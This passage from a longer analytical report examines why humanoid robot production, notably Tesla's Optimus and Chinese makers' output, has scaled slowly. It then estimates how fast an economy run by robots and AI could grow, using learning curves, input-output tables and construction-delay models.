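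Narayanan also says that simulations good enough to replace real-world practice would count against his view, as would AI that learns a skill in games or other easy settings and then applies it in messy ones. GPT-6 Astra's brief lead over specialised robot models is some evidence of this kind of transfer, though only on a benchmark.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate economic growth, expects a superintelligence to learn more than people do from each experiment. In an online discussion of his forecasts, he suggested that it might learn ten times as much from every trial and every unit produced. On a learning curve, that has the same effect as making ten times as many units. With *b* at 0.32, there would be a one-time drop in cost of about 52 percent. Cost would then keep falling by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, as before.

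A critic in the same discussion thought that greater intelligence should make the curve permanently steeper. Modern engineers can build a rope bridge that works first time, while people without physics might have needed a thousand failures to reach the same design. If cost fell by 30 percent per doubling instead of 20, the savings would overtake those from Davidson's one-time gain after about six doublings, and the gap would keep growing. Davidson replied that this would require the AI's advantage per unit to keep growing, from ten times to more than a thousand, and he saw no reason why it should. He accepted that an AI might continue to improve a product after people no longer could, and that new ways of organising research might bring a gain as large as 10,000 times, as the scientific method once did. On the 20 percent curve, a gain of that size would cut cost by about 95 percent.

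McNerney's model is consistent with both views. If AI makes more attempts of the same quality, or learns ten times as much from each, it moves along the existing curve faster. If it proposes changes that are much more likely to work even when the product is already good, γ falls and the curve becomes steeper. McNerney et al. say that γ depends partly on how effective inventors are, which partly supports the critic.

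Limited evidence suggests that AI could make a moderate number of experiments unnecessary. The measured savings from automated laboratories are mostly between twofold and tenfold, usually compared with weak alternatives and on narrow, repeatable tasks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that these laboratories show AI completing parts of the experimental cycle with particular equipment, but not yet working unattended as a general scientist. It also cites a study in which models that answered questions about a subject well were not reliably good at laboratory work.

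In von Hippel and Tyre's study of two factory machines, better analysis could in principle have prevented 15 of the 22 unforeseen problems, but not the other seven. If those proportions were typical, unlimited intelligence would prevent about two-thirds of such problems.

Data from the first factories run by AI may not settle the argument between Davidson and his critic. Davidson pointed out that a very large one-time gain could arrive gradually, and that it would then look just like a steeper curve for several doublings.

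## What has slowed the mass production of humanoid robots?

Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people so that they can use tools and workplaces designed for people. They are a test of the argument so far, because robots meant to automate factories must themselves be manufactured. Tesla, which is trying to give its robot human-like hands, has struggled to mass-produce it. Chinese companies have shipped tens of thousands of simpler robots, and their main difficulty is that few customers can yet use one for ordinary work.

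### Tesla's targets and its output

So far Tesla has installed machinery faster than it has built robots. Finxter's *10,000 Humanoid Surgeons?!* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, described an internal plan to build roughly 10,000 Optimus humanoids in 2025 but expected to end up with several thousand. Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia put Tesla's shipments for that year at a few hundred or fewer, though that figure may exclude robots Tesla kept for itself.

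Tesla's new targets in October 2025 were to unveil the third version of Optimus, V3, in February or March 2026 and to have a production line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars in early May and turned their part of the factory in Fremont, California, over to Optimus. Musk had become more cautious by then or soon after. Asked on a results call when production would start, he said he needed to "inject some reality into the situation", Wayt reports in *Elon Musk Strikes Unusually Cautious Tone on Tesla Call*.

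Tesla does not publish its weekly Optimus output. It left the entry for Optimus capacity blank in its report for the third quarter of 2026, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. The best figures come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Its *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported in September that output had risen about tenfold in recent months. The weekly numbers below are from two summaries of that report, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, and 财联社's *特斯拉Optimus新消息* (2026).

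| Period | Robots per week |
|---|---|
| April to June 2026 | a few dozen, in small test batches |
| August 2026 | several hundred |
| End of 2026 (target) | more than 1,000 |
| Fremont line at full rate (target) | about 20,000 |

On 21 October, Musk said that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of the line and would probably take "a year, maybe longer" to reach a million robots a year (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Tesla also announced its first production-quality robots, which suggests that many of those it built over the summer did not meet that standard.

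If "several hundred" means 300, output has to grow 67-fold, or about six doublings, to reach 20,000 robots a week. To reach that rate by October 2027, it would have to double every ten weeks. It grew faster than that over the summer, but a factory can go from 30 robots a week to 300 by adding people and fixing its worst stations. At 20,000 a week, a finished robot has to leave the line every 30 seconds, day and night.

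### Why are the hands so hard to make?

财联社 reports that Tesla's workers still assemble its robots' hands and forearms manually, because these contain more than 100 screws and other small parts. If each hand and forearm takes three hours, 45 full-time workers could assemble the pairs for 300 robots a week. At 20,000 robots a week, it would take 3,000 workers, so Tesla needs machines that can assemble them instead.

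Those machines are also causing problems. Optimus parts are much smaller than car parts and have to fit together more precisely, so an error that wouldn't matter in a car door can ruin a finger joint. As output rose, the equipment at several stations could not reliably keep parts aligned, and some newly developed tools and machines did not always work.

A correctly built hand also has to last. Each finger needs several actuators, which are motors with gears or screws that move a joint. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand. If each actuator had a 99.9 percent chance of surviving a year's work, the chance that all 100 in a pair of hands would survive is only about 90 percent (0.999^100). A million robots would then need about 95,000 hand repairs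 in their first year.

Some of the touch sensors also seem to be unreliable. Tesla has therefore developed a glove with the sensors built in, so that a technician can replace them without replacing the expensive hand they used to be attached to. It plans to use the glove on a new model next year.

Robots may not need such complicated hands. Denain and Rivière point out that warehouses and light manufacturing often don't require full dexterity, and that better software has repeatedly made up for limited hardware. The company Physical Intelligence, for example, has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Tesla chose the harder design because it wants a robot that can do nearly anything a person can.

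### Parts that no one was making

Musk blames the slow start on how much of the robot is new. On its second-quarter results call, Tesla (2026) said it could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens for its electric cars from existing suppliers. For Optimus, Musk said, "there is no supply chain", so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. He therefore expected the first part of the production ramp to be long and flat.

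This claim is too strong for the industry as a whole. Factories make about 7 billion cameras a year, and even a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. Bearings, batteries and wiring are just as plentiful. Chinese factories already make many of the motors, sensors and joint parts that humanoids use. The shortage is in a few precise mechanical parts and in parts that fit only Optimus.

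The scarcest parts are reducers, the gearboxes between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 slows 3,000 turns a minute to 30 and, apart from friction, multiplies the turning force by 100. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. They have to be precise because any looseness between the gears causes a larger error further along the limb. If a shoulder can wobble by a tenth of a degree, a hand 70 centimetres away can be off by 1.2 millimetres, which is enough to miss a small screw hole.

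Some joints use planetary roller screws instead. These have threaded rollers around a central screw and convert a motor's rotation into a strong push in a straight line. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes enough of them for about 1.5 million humanoids a year, though they think the true figure is probably higher because few producers publish data.

McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* finds that suppliers of many of the most critical and expensive components are still in the early stages of preparing for large-scale production. Some of Tesla's suppliers made good parts for prototypes and small batches but struggled at higher volumes, as factories often do when they move to full production. Tesla's Optimus robot has about 10,000 parts, and Musk says production can go only as fast as the slowest of them. He also expects a shortage of AI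 chips to limit production later, and wants Tesla to build its own chip factory to prevent that.

### Freezing the design or improving it

Tesla is equipping a production line for Optimus, a robot it still intends to change. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that parts of the design are changing because Musk wants the robot to be safe, reliable and long-lasting. Tesla says it will keep iterating on the hardware and the manufacturing process, and it does not plan to sell the V3 version. It also plans to fit a new computer chip around April 2027.

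Freezing a design speeds up production because suppliers can order durable tools, engineers can tune each machine for one set of parts, and every fix stays useful. But it also builds known weaknesses into every unit. Suppose a line starts at 300 robots a week and grows by 10 percent a week while the design stays the same, and each redesign of the hand sets growth back four weeks. After half a year, the line makes about 3,600 robots a week with a frozen design, compared with about 1,700 with two redesigns. But if the frozen hand wears out after six months, the company will have built about 33,000 robots that need new hands.

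Deciding whether to freeze the design is harder for Tesla than for Intel, which freezes its manufacturing process when it copies a factory. By then, Intel's chips already work and customers want as many as they can get. Tesla's Optimus robot is not yet durable or capable enough to sell, so freezing its design now would mostly mean building more unfinished robots.

One compromise is to freeze the design of only the parts that already work. According to 易, Tesla's managers say that most of the robot's mechanical and electrical design is settled and that the hands remain the hardest part. Tesla could order permanent tools for the legs and torso while it keeps changing the hands. This works only if each new hand fits the existing forearm, uses the same connectors and weighs about the same.

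Tesla reportedly plans to lease its early robots, rather than sell them, to companies whose workplaces resemble its own. Leasing would let Tesla take a robot back when a fault appears, upgrade its mechanical parts and keep collecting data from its work. Each upgrade would still require transporting a 70-kilogram machine and paying for the new parts.

Tesla also has a reason to build many robots before their design is finished. It collects training data from its large fleet of cars but has no such fleet of robots, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 and have them practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. At 300 a week, the first 10,000 would take about eight months. If Tesla then changes the shape of the fingers or the position of the sensors, what the robots have learned about gripping may transfer poorly, and they would have to repeat some of the practice.

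### Chinese makers build more robots, mostly for other uses

Chinese companies have avoided much of this difficulty by selling simpler robots. Makers worldwide shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). The five largest makers in the first half of the year were all Chinese, and 杨's *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (2026) gives the figures for each.

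| Maker | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | about 9,700 | 43% |
| Unitree | more than 7,000 | 31% |
| Galbot | more than 1,100 | 5% |
| UBTech | about 1,000 | 4.4% |
| Leju | 650 | 2.9% |

These numbers are uncertain. Counterpoint counted 22,000 for the half-year, another firm counted 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The head of another Chinese industry body put the figure at more than 40,000, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a humanoid, since some of these robots have wheels instead of legs. Whichever total is right, Chinese companies made nearly all of the robots.

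AgiBot's shipments average about 370 robots a week, close to Tesla's weekly production in August. The gap between Tesla and the leading Chinese makers is therefore smaller in production than in sales. AgiBot sends its robots to customers, while Tesla keeps most of its own for testing, training and data collection.

Much of the Chinese volume consists of small models such as Unitree's G1, which are popular for shows, teaching and research, none of which requires a hand that can assemble phones for thousands of hours. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker with more ambitious plans for dexterity, is on a schedule much like Tesla's. *China's Humanoid Robots Are Walking Off The Assembly Line On Their Own* (Richman, 2026) reports that XPeng finished the first of its Iron robots on a line it describes as 80 percent automated, expects mass production by the end of 2026 and plans deliveries in 2027. This suggests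 that Tesla's delay has more to do with the type of robot than with the country or the company.

AgiBot had made 20,000 robots in total by September. Even so, the company told the state-run Global Times that building a working prototype, designing a product for mass production, and setting up supply, quality control and maintenance were "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

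### Who buys them?

Counterpoint Research (2026) reports that over 60 percent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research, education and data collection. Another 19 percent guided visitors or served shoppers. Another 13 percent went into manufacturing and 5 percent into warehousing and logistics, so only about 4,000 robots went into work that would expand physical production.

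TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a different estimate, that more than 70 percent went to industrial and commercial uses. The two figures may conflict less than they seem to, since "commercial" can include a robot that greets customers in a shop.

Factory use is growing from this small base. UBTech, whose customers are mainly car and electronics manufacturers, has raised its 2026 shipment forecast for Walker S robots to 5,000, up from 2,000 to 3,000. AgiBot's G2 robots work on lines that make consumer electronics and car parts, and a wheeled robot from Galbot passed its acceptance test on a battery line at CATL. But in the third quarter, most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and public venues.

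That makes an older forecast look doubtful. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72 percent of installations in 2027, which would require their share to rise about fourfold within roughly a year.

*China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) concluded in September that mass production had exceeded proven demand, and that the next test was whether the robots could work reliably and cheaply enough to justify the scale of production. There is real demand from buyers such as universities and theme parks, and Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of the year. But each of these buyers needs only a few robots, for laboratories or shows, while a factory that found a robot cheaper than a worker might order hundreds.

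### Making the robots and making them worth buying

Two separate things can limit humanoid sales: how many robots a company can make and how useful they are. A company that can't make enough robots has a waiting list. If its robots aren't useful enough, it has unsold stock, or sells to people who want them for something other than labour. People often confuse the two limits, treating slow sales as evidence that humanoids are hard to make, or high output as evidence that they are useful.

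Cheaper production alone would not solve the second problem, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a robot costs $25,000, in the middle of the price range Musk has promised, and works for 8,000 hours before it wears out. It then costs about $3 an hour, ignoring electricity and repairs. If it works half as fast as a person, the work a person does in an hour costs about $6. A supervisor earning $30 an hour raises that to about $12 when overseeing ten robots and $66 when overseeing one, which is more than twice the cost of having the supervisor do the work. Halving the price of the robot would save only about $3 in each case.

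Optimus still needs close supervision. In Tesla's factories it works in controlled areas on specific tasks Tesla has trained and programmed it to do, and people familiar with the project say its behaviour can be hard to predict outside that training. To gather more data, Tesla asked some factory workers in January to wear suits that record their movements. This strained relations because the workers believed Tesla was designing the robots to replace them.

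The two limits also affect each other. Low volumes keep robots expensive and give engineers fewer machines to study for wear. Weak demand makes suppliers reluctant to build gear factories. Tesla faces both limits. It cannot build Optimus at the planned rate, and it cannot yet offer other companies a robot that works without close attention. Musk hopes to solve enough of these problems to start delivering robots to outside customers around the end of 2027.

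### How many could the world build by 2030?

In April 2026, Denain and Rivière estimated how fast robot production could grow if the robots' usefulness no longer limited it. They assumed that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, so that demand is almost unlimited and funding is not a constraint. They also assumed that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion, without help from superintelligent AI or the robots themselves.

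The supply of parts limits how many humanoid robots can be built. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid uses six, so there are enough for 500,000 robots. It also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers, which at four per robot are enough for the same number. These estimates assume that every reducer goes to humanoids, so the practical limit is lower. They also assume fairly simple hands. If many companies adopted hands as complex as Tesla's, each robot could need three times as many reducers or more.

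Reducer production is easier to expand than chip production, because reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and do not need clean rooms. The estimate is that supply will double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. With a surge, supply could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Building factories delays the start of mass production. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an American car plant can take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Because the companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, they would have only about two years of rapid growth before the end of 2030.

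Putting these together, Denain and Rivière judge that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on time. They think more than 15 million would take unusually good luck and probably robots with simple hands. Their separate estimate, based on how demand shocks such as the Second World War accelerated production, is higher, at 10 to 30 million.

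Output since then has roughly matched the trend they started from. They counted about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, doubling every six months, which would give 64,000 in 2026. If makers ship as many in the fourth quarter as in the third, Counterpoint's total for the year will be about 54,000. That is only a ninth of the number the supply of reducers would allow, so a worldwide shortage of reducers cannot explain why more humanoids are not in use this year, although some companies may be short of particular parts.

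Tesla's experience fits less well with the estimate's emphasis on building factories. Tesla installed most of the Fremont line within six months of building its last Model S, which is at the fast end of the range for a converted plant, but Musk expects the line to need at least another year to reach its planned rate. A shortage of parts may also slow production. Tesla's target of a million robots a year would require twice the world's current output of reducers, and its complicated hands add to that demand. The target could still be possible, because Tesla makes many parts itself and uses its own mix of gears and screws, but completing the Fremont line would not be enough to meet it.

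Sales forecasts for 2030 are much lower than any of these production estimates. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects shipments of just over 510,000. Reducer makers' current expansion plans could support at least three times that many robots, which implies that IDC expects demand, rather than the supply of reducers, to limit shipments. If robots become broadly useful at the end of 2029 instead of 2027, the millions of robots that look achievable for 2030 would also come later, though perhaps by less than two years, since suppliers would have had more time to expand.

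## How fast could an economy of robots and AI grow despite these delays?

If robots could do every job involved in making more robots, machines and factories, physical production could probably double every one to two years with existing methods. Today's economy would need several years to reach that pace. Construction delays slow this growth but do not stop it, because most of it comes from copying proven designs. These estimates are based on already having capable robots, so they cannot be used to predict how soon the growth would begin.

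### Why would physical growth start later than AI progress?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for accelerating growth in physical production once robots can build robots and factories. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, they expect the explosion to start after AI has taken over mental work, because physical jobs are more varied than tasks such as AI research and there are fewer records of them for AI to learn from.

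They also expect it to go more slowly. AI chips double in computing power per dollar about every two years, and the efficiency of AI software doubles in a year or less. They guess that robot technology takes one to four years to improve as much. A company that trains a better AI model can also run millions of copies almost at once, while a company that perfected a humanoid robot would need years to build millions of them.

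Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. First AI directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally very small machines build almost anything.

In the first stage, AI would make human workers more productive without any new robots. Workers might wear cameras and microphones, and AI would use the recordings to advise each person, improve factories and coordinate large projects. The very best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. If AI brought everyone up to those levels, and enough office workers took manual jobs to double the manual workforce, output would be up to 12 times as high (2 × 3 × 2). Davidson and Hadshar estimate a gain of about tenfold.

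The estimated 12-fold gain looks too high. The factor of three for better-run firms is the most doubtful part, because firms differ for reasons that AI cannot change, such as location. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by the researcher Damon Binder, uses data on individual American plants. A plant at the 90th percentile makes roughly 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant, but only about a third of the variation comes from things AI could supply, such as good management. On those figures, AI would raise the average plant's output by about 12 percent. Replacing the factor of three with 1.12 cuts the total gain from 12-fold to about 4.5-fold.

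Machines also limit output, since giving the operator better advice doesn't make plastic cool faster in the mould. A plant that runs 80 hours a week can roughly double its output by running all 168, but it usually needs more equipment to go much further.

### Two rough estimates of a doubling time

Once robots replace human workers, growth depends on how quickly robots can increase their own numbers. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimates how much faster it could double with today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

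One way to estimate the growth rate is to compare what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that added value had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years (5.4/2.6). Davidson and Hadshar think that AI management could shorten this by a factor of two to four. The doubling time could be longer because complex factories often take more than a year to build and the calculation ignores the cost of labour. They expect running factories day and night to make up for the labour cost, and estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

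The other method estimates the doubling time from how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. If a robot worked three times as many hours and got twice as much done in each, its work would be worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the $100,000 includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because a factory normally makes robots for years. Doubling the number of robots every five months would require building new factories within weeks. Allowing for this raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then lower it to about one year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

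The second method's result depends heavily on how good the robots are. A robot that worked three shifts at half a person's speed would do $60,000 worth of work a year and take 20 months to pay for itself, before counting the cost of repairs or supervision. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight. Their appendix also reaches a more cautious conclusion than their main text, with a doubling time "on the order of a few years".

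Later doublings will probably come faster as robots become cheaper to make. In the last stage of this growth, the number of tiny machines might double in days or weeks. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so such growth is physically possible, but nobody has designed a machine that could reproduce that quickly.

### What do input-output tables show?

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes a much more detailed estimate from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For example, they show the value of the aluminium in each dollar's worth of aircraft and of the electricity in each dollar's worth of aluminium. Binder used American tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, along with data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

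The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

An example shows how to calculate a growth rate from the tables. Suppose $100 worth of machinery makes $150 worth of goods in a year. Production uses up $70 of those goods as materials and energy, and another $10 replaces worn-out machinery. If all of the remaining $70 becomes new machinery, the stock grows by 70 percent.

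An economy with hundreds of industries also needs the right mix of output, because surplus shoes cannot replace a missing machine tool. Binder therefore looks for the mix that lets every industry grow at the same rate, as fast as possible. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this mix. That shared rate is the economy's maximum self-reproduction rate, meaning how fast it could grow if people consumed nothing and every industry put its whole surplus into expansion.

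This economy has no human workers. Robots that cost $30,000 each do the physical work, running nearly all 8,760 hours of the year, and AI in data centres does the cognitive work. At a wage of $30 an hour, such a robot would pay for itself in six weeks. In the fastest-growing economy, robots make up only 1.4 percent of output and data centres 0.5 percent. Machinery makes up 17 percent and construction almost 20 percent, compared with about 1 percent and 5 percent in the United States today.

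Binder gives growth as a continuous rate, so the doubling time in years is 0.693 divided by the rate. In the table, each row from the third down keeps the assumptions of the row above it.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment runs as much as it does today | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Plants run round the clock, with normal stops for maintenance | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
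| Mining and energy need more equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| New equipment takes a month to come into use and buildings six | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The result does not depend much on the price of robots. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the rate of 0.79 falls to 0.46, which still means doubling every year and a half. But the cost of computing could be off by more than a factor of ten, because Binder relies on an estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000.

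Metals would not limit growth much either, since miners can turn to poorer ores and manufacturers can often use aluminium instead of copper. Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. If the economy switched entirely to electricity at the prices expected for 2030, the rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries. The real rate with solar is probably lower, since four hours of storage would not keep a factory running through the night.

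### Getting there from today's economy

An economy that makes mostly consumer goods and services cannot start doubling every year, because it has too few of the machines that make machines. Binder also modelled the change from today's mix of industries, starting from the moment AI can do all the work and keeping people's consumption at or above its present level.

In this model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts small. Electricity output grows most slowly because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment for each unit of power. With plausible construction delays and rates of saving, energy output takes four to five years to double. The next doubling takes only a little over two years, because by then the economy has most of the heavy industry it needs. The number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions in the first few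 years, which is broadly consistent with Denain and Rivière's estimate based on the supply of parts.

The whole economy's first doubling would be slow even if nothing went wrong. If the automated part started at 1 percent of the economy and doubled every year without help from the rest, it would take 6.6 years to match the rest, or 3.2 years if it started at 10 percent. Investment from the rest of the economy shortens this wait. Converting existing buildings helps little, because most are homes or still in use.

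### How much do construction delays matter?

A half-built factory ties up steel and machinery that could be used for production elsewhere. The faster the economy grows, the more output it loses while waiting for the factory to be finished.

A simplified model shows the size of the effect. It is only an illustration, since it treats the whole economy as one kind of machine. Each machine makes new machines at a rate of 0.79 a year, but every new machine takes *L* years to come into use. The machines that start work today were made *L* years ago, when the stock was smaller by a factor of e^(−*gL*), where *g* is the growth rate. So *g* has to satisfy

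*g* = 0.79 × e^(−*gL*)

| Delay before new machines start work | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 years |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 1.9 years |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years |

A two-year delay roughly doubles the doubling time, and a five-year delay only about triples it. Growth continues during the wait because the existing machines keep producing. The simple model agrees well with the full calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which gives a growth rate of 0.58 when all buildings and equipment arrive half a year late.

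The delay in the equation is shorter than the time it takes to build a factory, because builders use materials gradually. If construction takes six months, the average piece of steel is used about three months before the factory is finished. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, so their average delay is six months to a year.

Long delays also reduce the value of better machines. Suppose a new design doubled what each machine could make. With no delay, the doubling time would halve, from 0.9 years to a little over five months. With a two-year delay, it would fall only from 1.9 years to 1.3.

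### What does the calculation leave out?

The largest omission is the work of developing robots. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a machine. He also argues that the machines are already good enough, because people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. He accepts that current AI is not close to doing every remote job. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* points out that such forecasts assume progress in robotics depends mainly on intelligence rather than real-world experiments.

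Experiments done before growth begins only postpone it, whereas delays that recur in every doubling slow it down. Suppose production would otherwise double every 1.2 years. If the robots need two more years of prototypes and tests first, production at any later date will be less than a third of what it would have been, but it will grow just as fast. If delays instead stretch every doubling to 1.9 years, production after ten years will be about an eighth of what it would have been, and it will keep falling further behind.

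The owners would probably still do some iteration to improve the robots. If they paused expansion for three months at each doubling to retool, the doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to 1.45. A new design would have to raise the growth rate by about a quarter to make up for the pause by the end of the next doubling. They could avoid some of this delay by retooling a few factories at a time while the others kept making the old model.

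The main calculation also assumes that a new factory soon works as well as the average old one. Ramping up production takes longer than that, as Tesla has found with its nearly complete Optimus line. If the ramp added six months to the average delay, the doubling time in the simplified model would rise from 1.2 years to 1.4. Factories that copied a mature process exactly would probably lose less time.

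A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that the one-year figure is too cautious and puts the doubling time at four to eight months. Robots do not need offices or driver's cabs. When output doubles every year, it also makes sense to build cheaper machines that wear out sooner and to bring back older methods that used more workers and less equipment. For example, a steel mill in 1947 needed far more people than a modern one but less machinery per ton.

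These savings are plausible, but most of them require new designs. Someone would have to develop a truck without a cab, find out how thin a cheap machine's frame can be without bending, and adapt a 1947 steel mill to robots. In addition, the estimates of how much equipment could shrink came from Anthropic's Claude and were not based on measurements. The one-year figure is safer because it relies on methods that factories were using in 2017.

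The tables can show how quickly an automated economy could copy itself, but not whether anyone will manage to automate it. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder about the series, fairly objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

### Could chips or power equipment hold everything back?

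Advanced chips are the most obvious possible bottleneck, since every robot needs computing power. Chip factories are among the most complicated things people build, and a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats data centres as a very small part of the economy. That suggests their cost would be manageable, but they could still limit growth if they expand too slowly, just as a shortage of a cheap part can stop a production line.

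So far, AI computing has grown faster than the whole economy would have to grow in Binder's model. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026. Better chips account for part of this growth. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, as Davidson and Hadshar estimate, better chips contributed a factor of about 1.4 a year and higher spending about 1.8, which means spending doubled about every 15 months.

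Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. If the number of chip factories doubled only every two years but AI software doubled in efficiency every year, the factories' chips could support about 2.8 times as much AI labour each year as the year before. However, *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than supply, so robots would have to compete with other uses for computing power.

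One industry can grow this fast by drawing materials and workers from others, but it is much harder for all industries to grow this fast at once. The AI boom has already raised memory chip prices and made circuit boards scarce. Board shipments are growing by about 13 percent a year, and at that rate they take more than five years to double.

Power equipment is also in short supply, with multi-year backlogs for large transformers and turbines. Binder leaves these waits out of the growth calculation because they are queues, and a transformer takes only about three months to make. If a factory makes 100 transformers a year and has 300 on order, a new buyer will wait about three years. Doubling the factory's capacity would cut the wait to a year and a half, though each transformer would still take three months to make.

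Leaving out the queues makes sense once every supplier is growing at the same rate, but it is harder to justify for the first few years, when suppliers have to decide whether to expand. A transformer maker that doubles its factory loses money if orders then fall, so it may prefer a long queue. Electricity is also the slowest part of the transition, so caution among makers of electrical equipment would delay the first doubling more than later ones.

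### Why do many economists expect much less?

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, expects AI to raise total factor productivity by about 0.55 percent over a decade, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs behind a similar figure that Acemoglu published in 2024:

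- AI can affect tasks that account for 20 percent of GDP.
- Companies can profitably automate 23 percent of those tasks.
- Automation cuts the cost of each by 27 percent on average.
- Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the value produced.

Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.66 percent. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent, and got 6.8 percent. The formula adds up savings on existing tasks and leaves out robots that build more robots, so even the higher result does not estimate the growth Binder describes. Binder also objects that Acemoglu in effect assumed AI would stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years.

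Economists who do consider very capable AI raise a more serious objection. Charles Jones of Stanford calculates that if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of all inputs, GDP would rise by only 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). A manufacturer, for example, would still have to wait for its mould even if AI could do unlimited design work.

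The size of the gain depends on how far plentiful tasks can make up for scarce ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is zero if production needs every task in fixed proportions. If tasks that account for a fraction *s* of costs become free and unlimited, and the supply of everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of

(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

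With *s* at one half, a σ of 0.2 gives Jones's 19 percent gain in output. A σ of 0.5 would double output, and a σ of 0.8 would raise it 16-fold. Small disagreements about σ therefore produce very different forecasts, and we have no experience of AI on this scale from which to measure σ.

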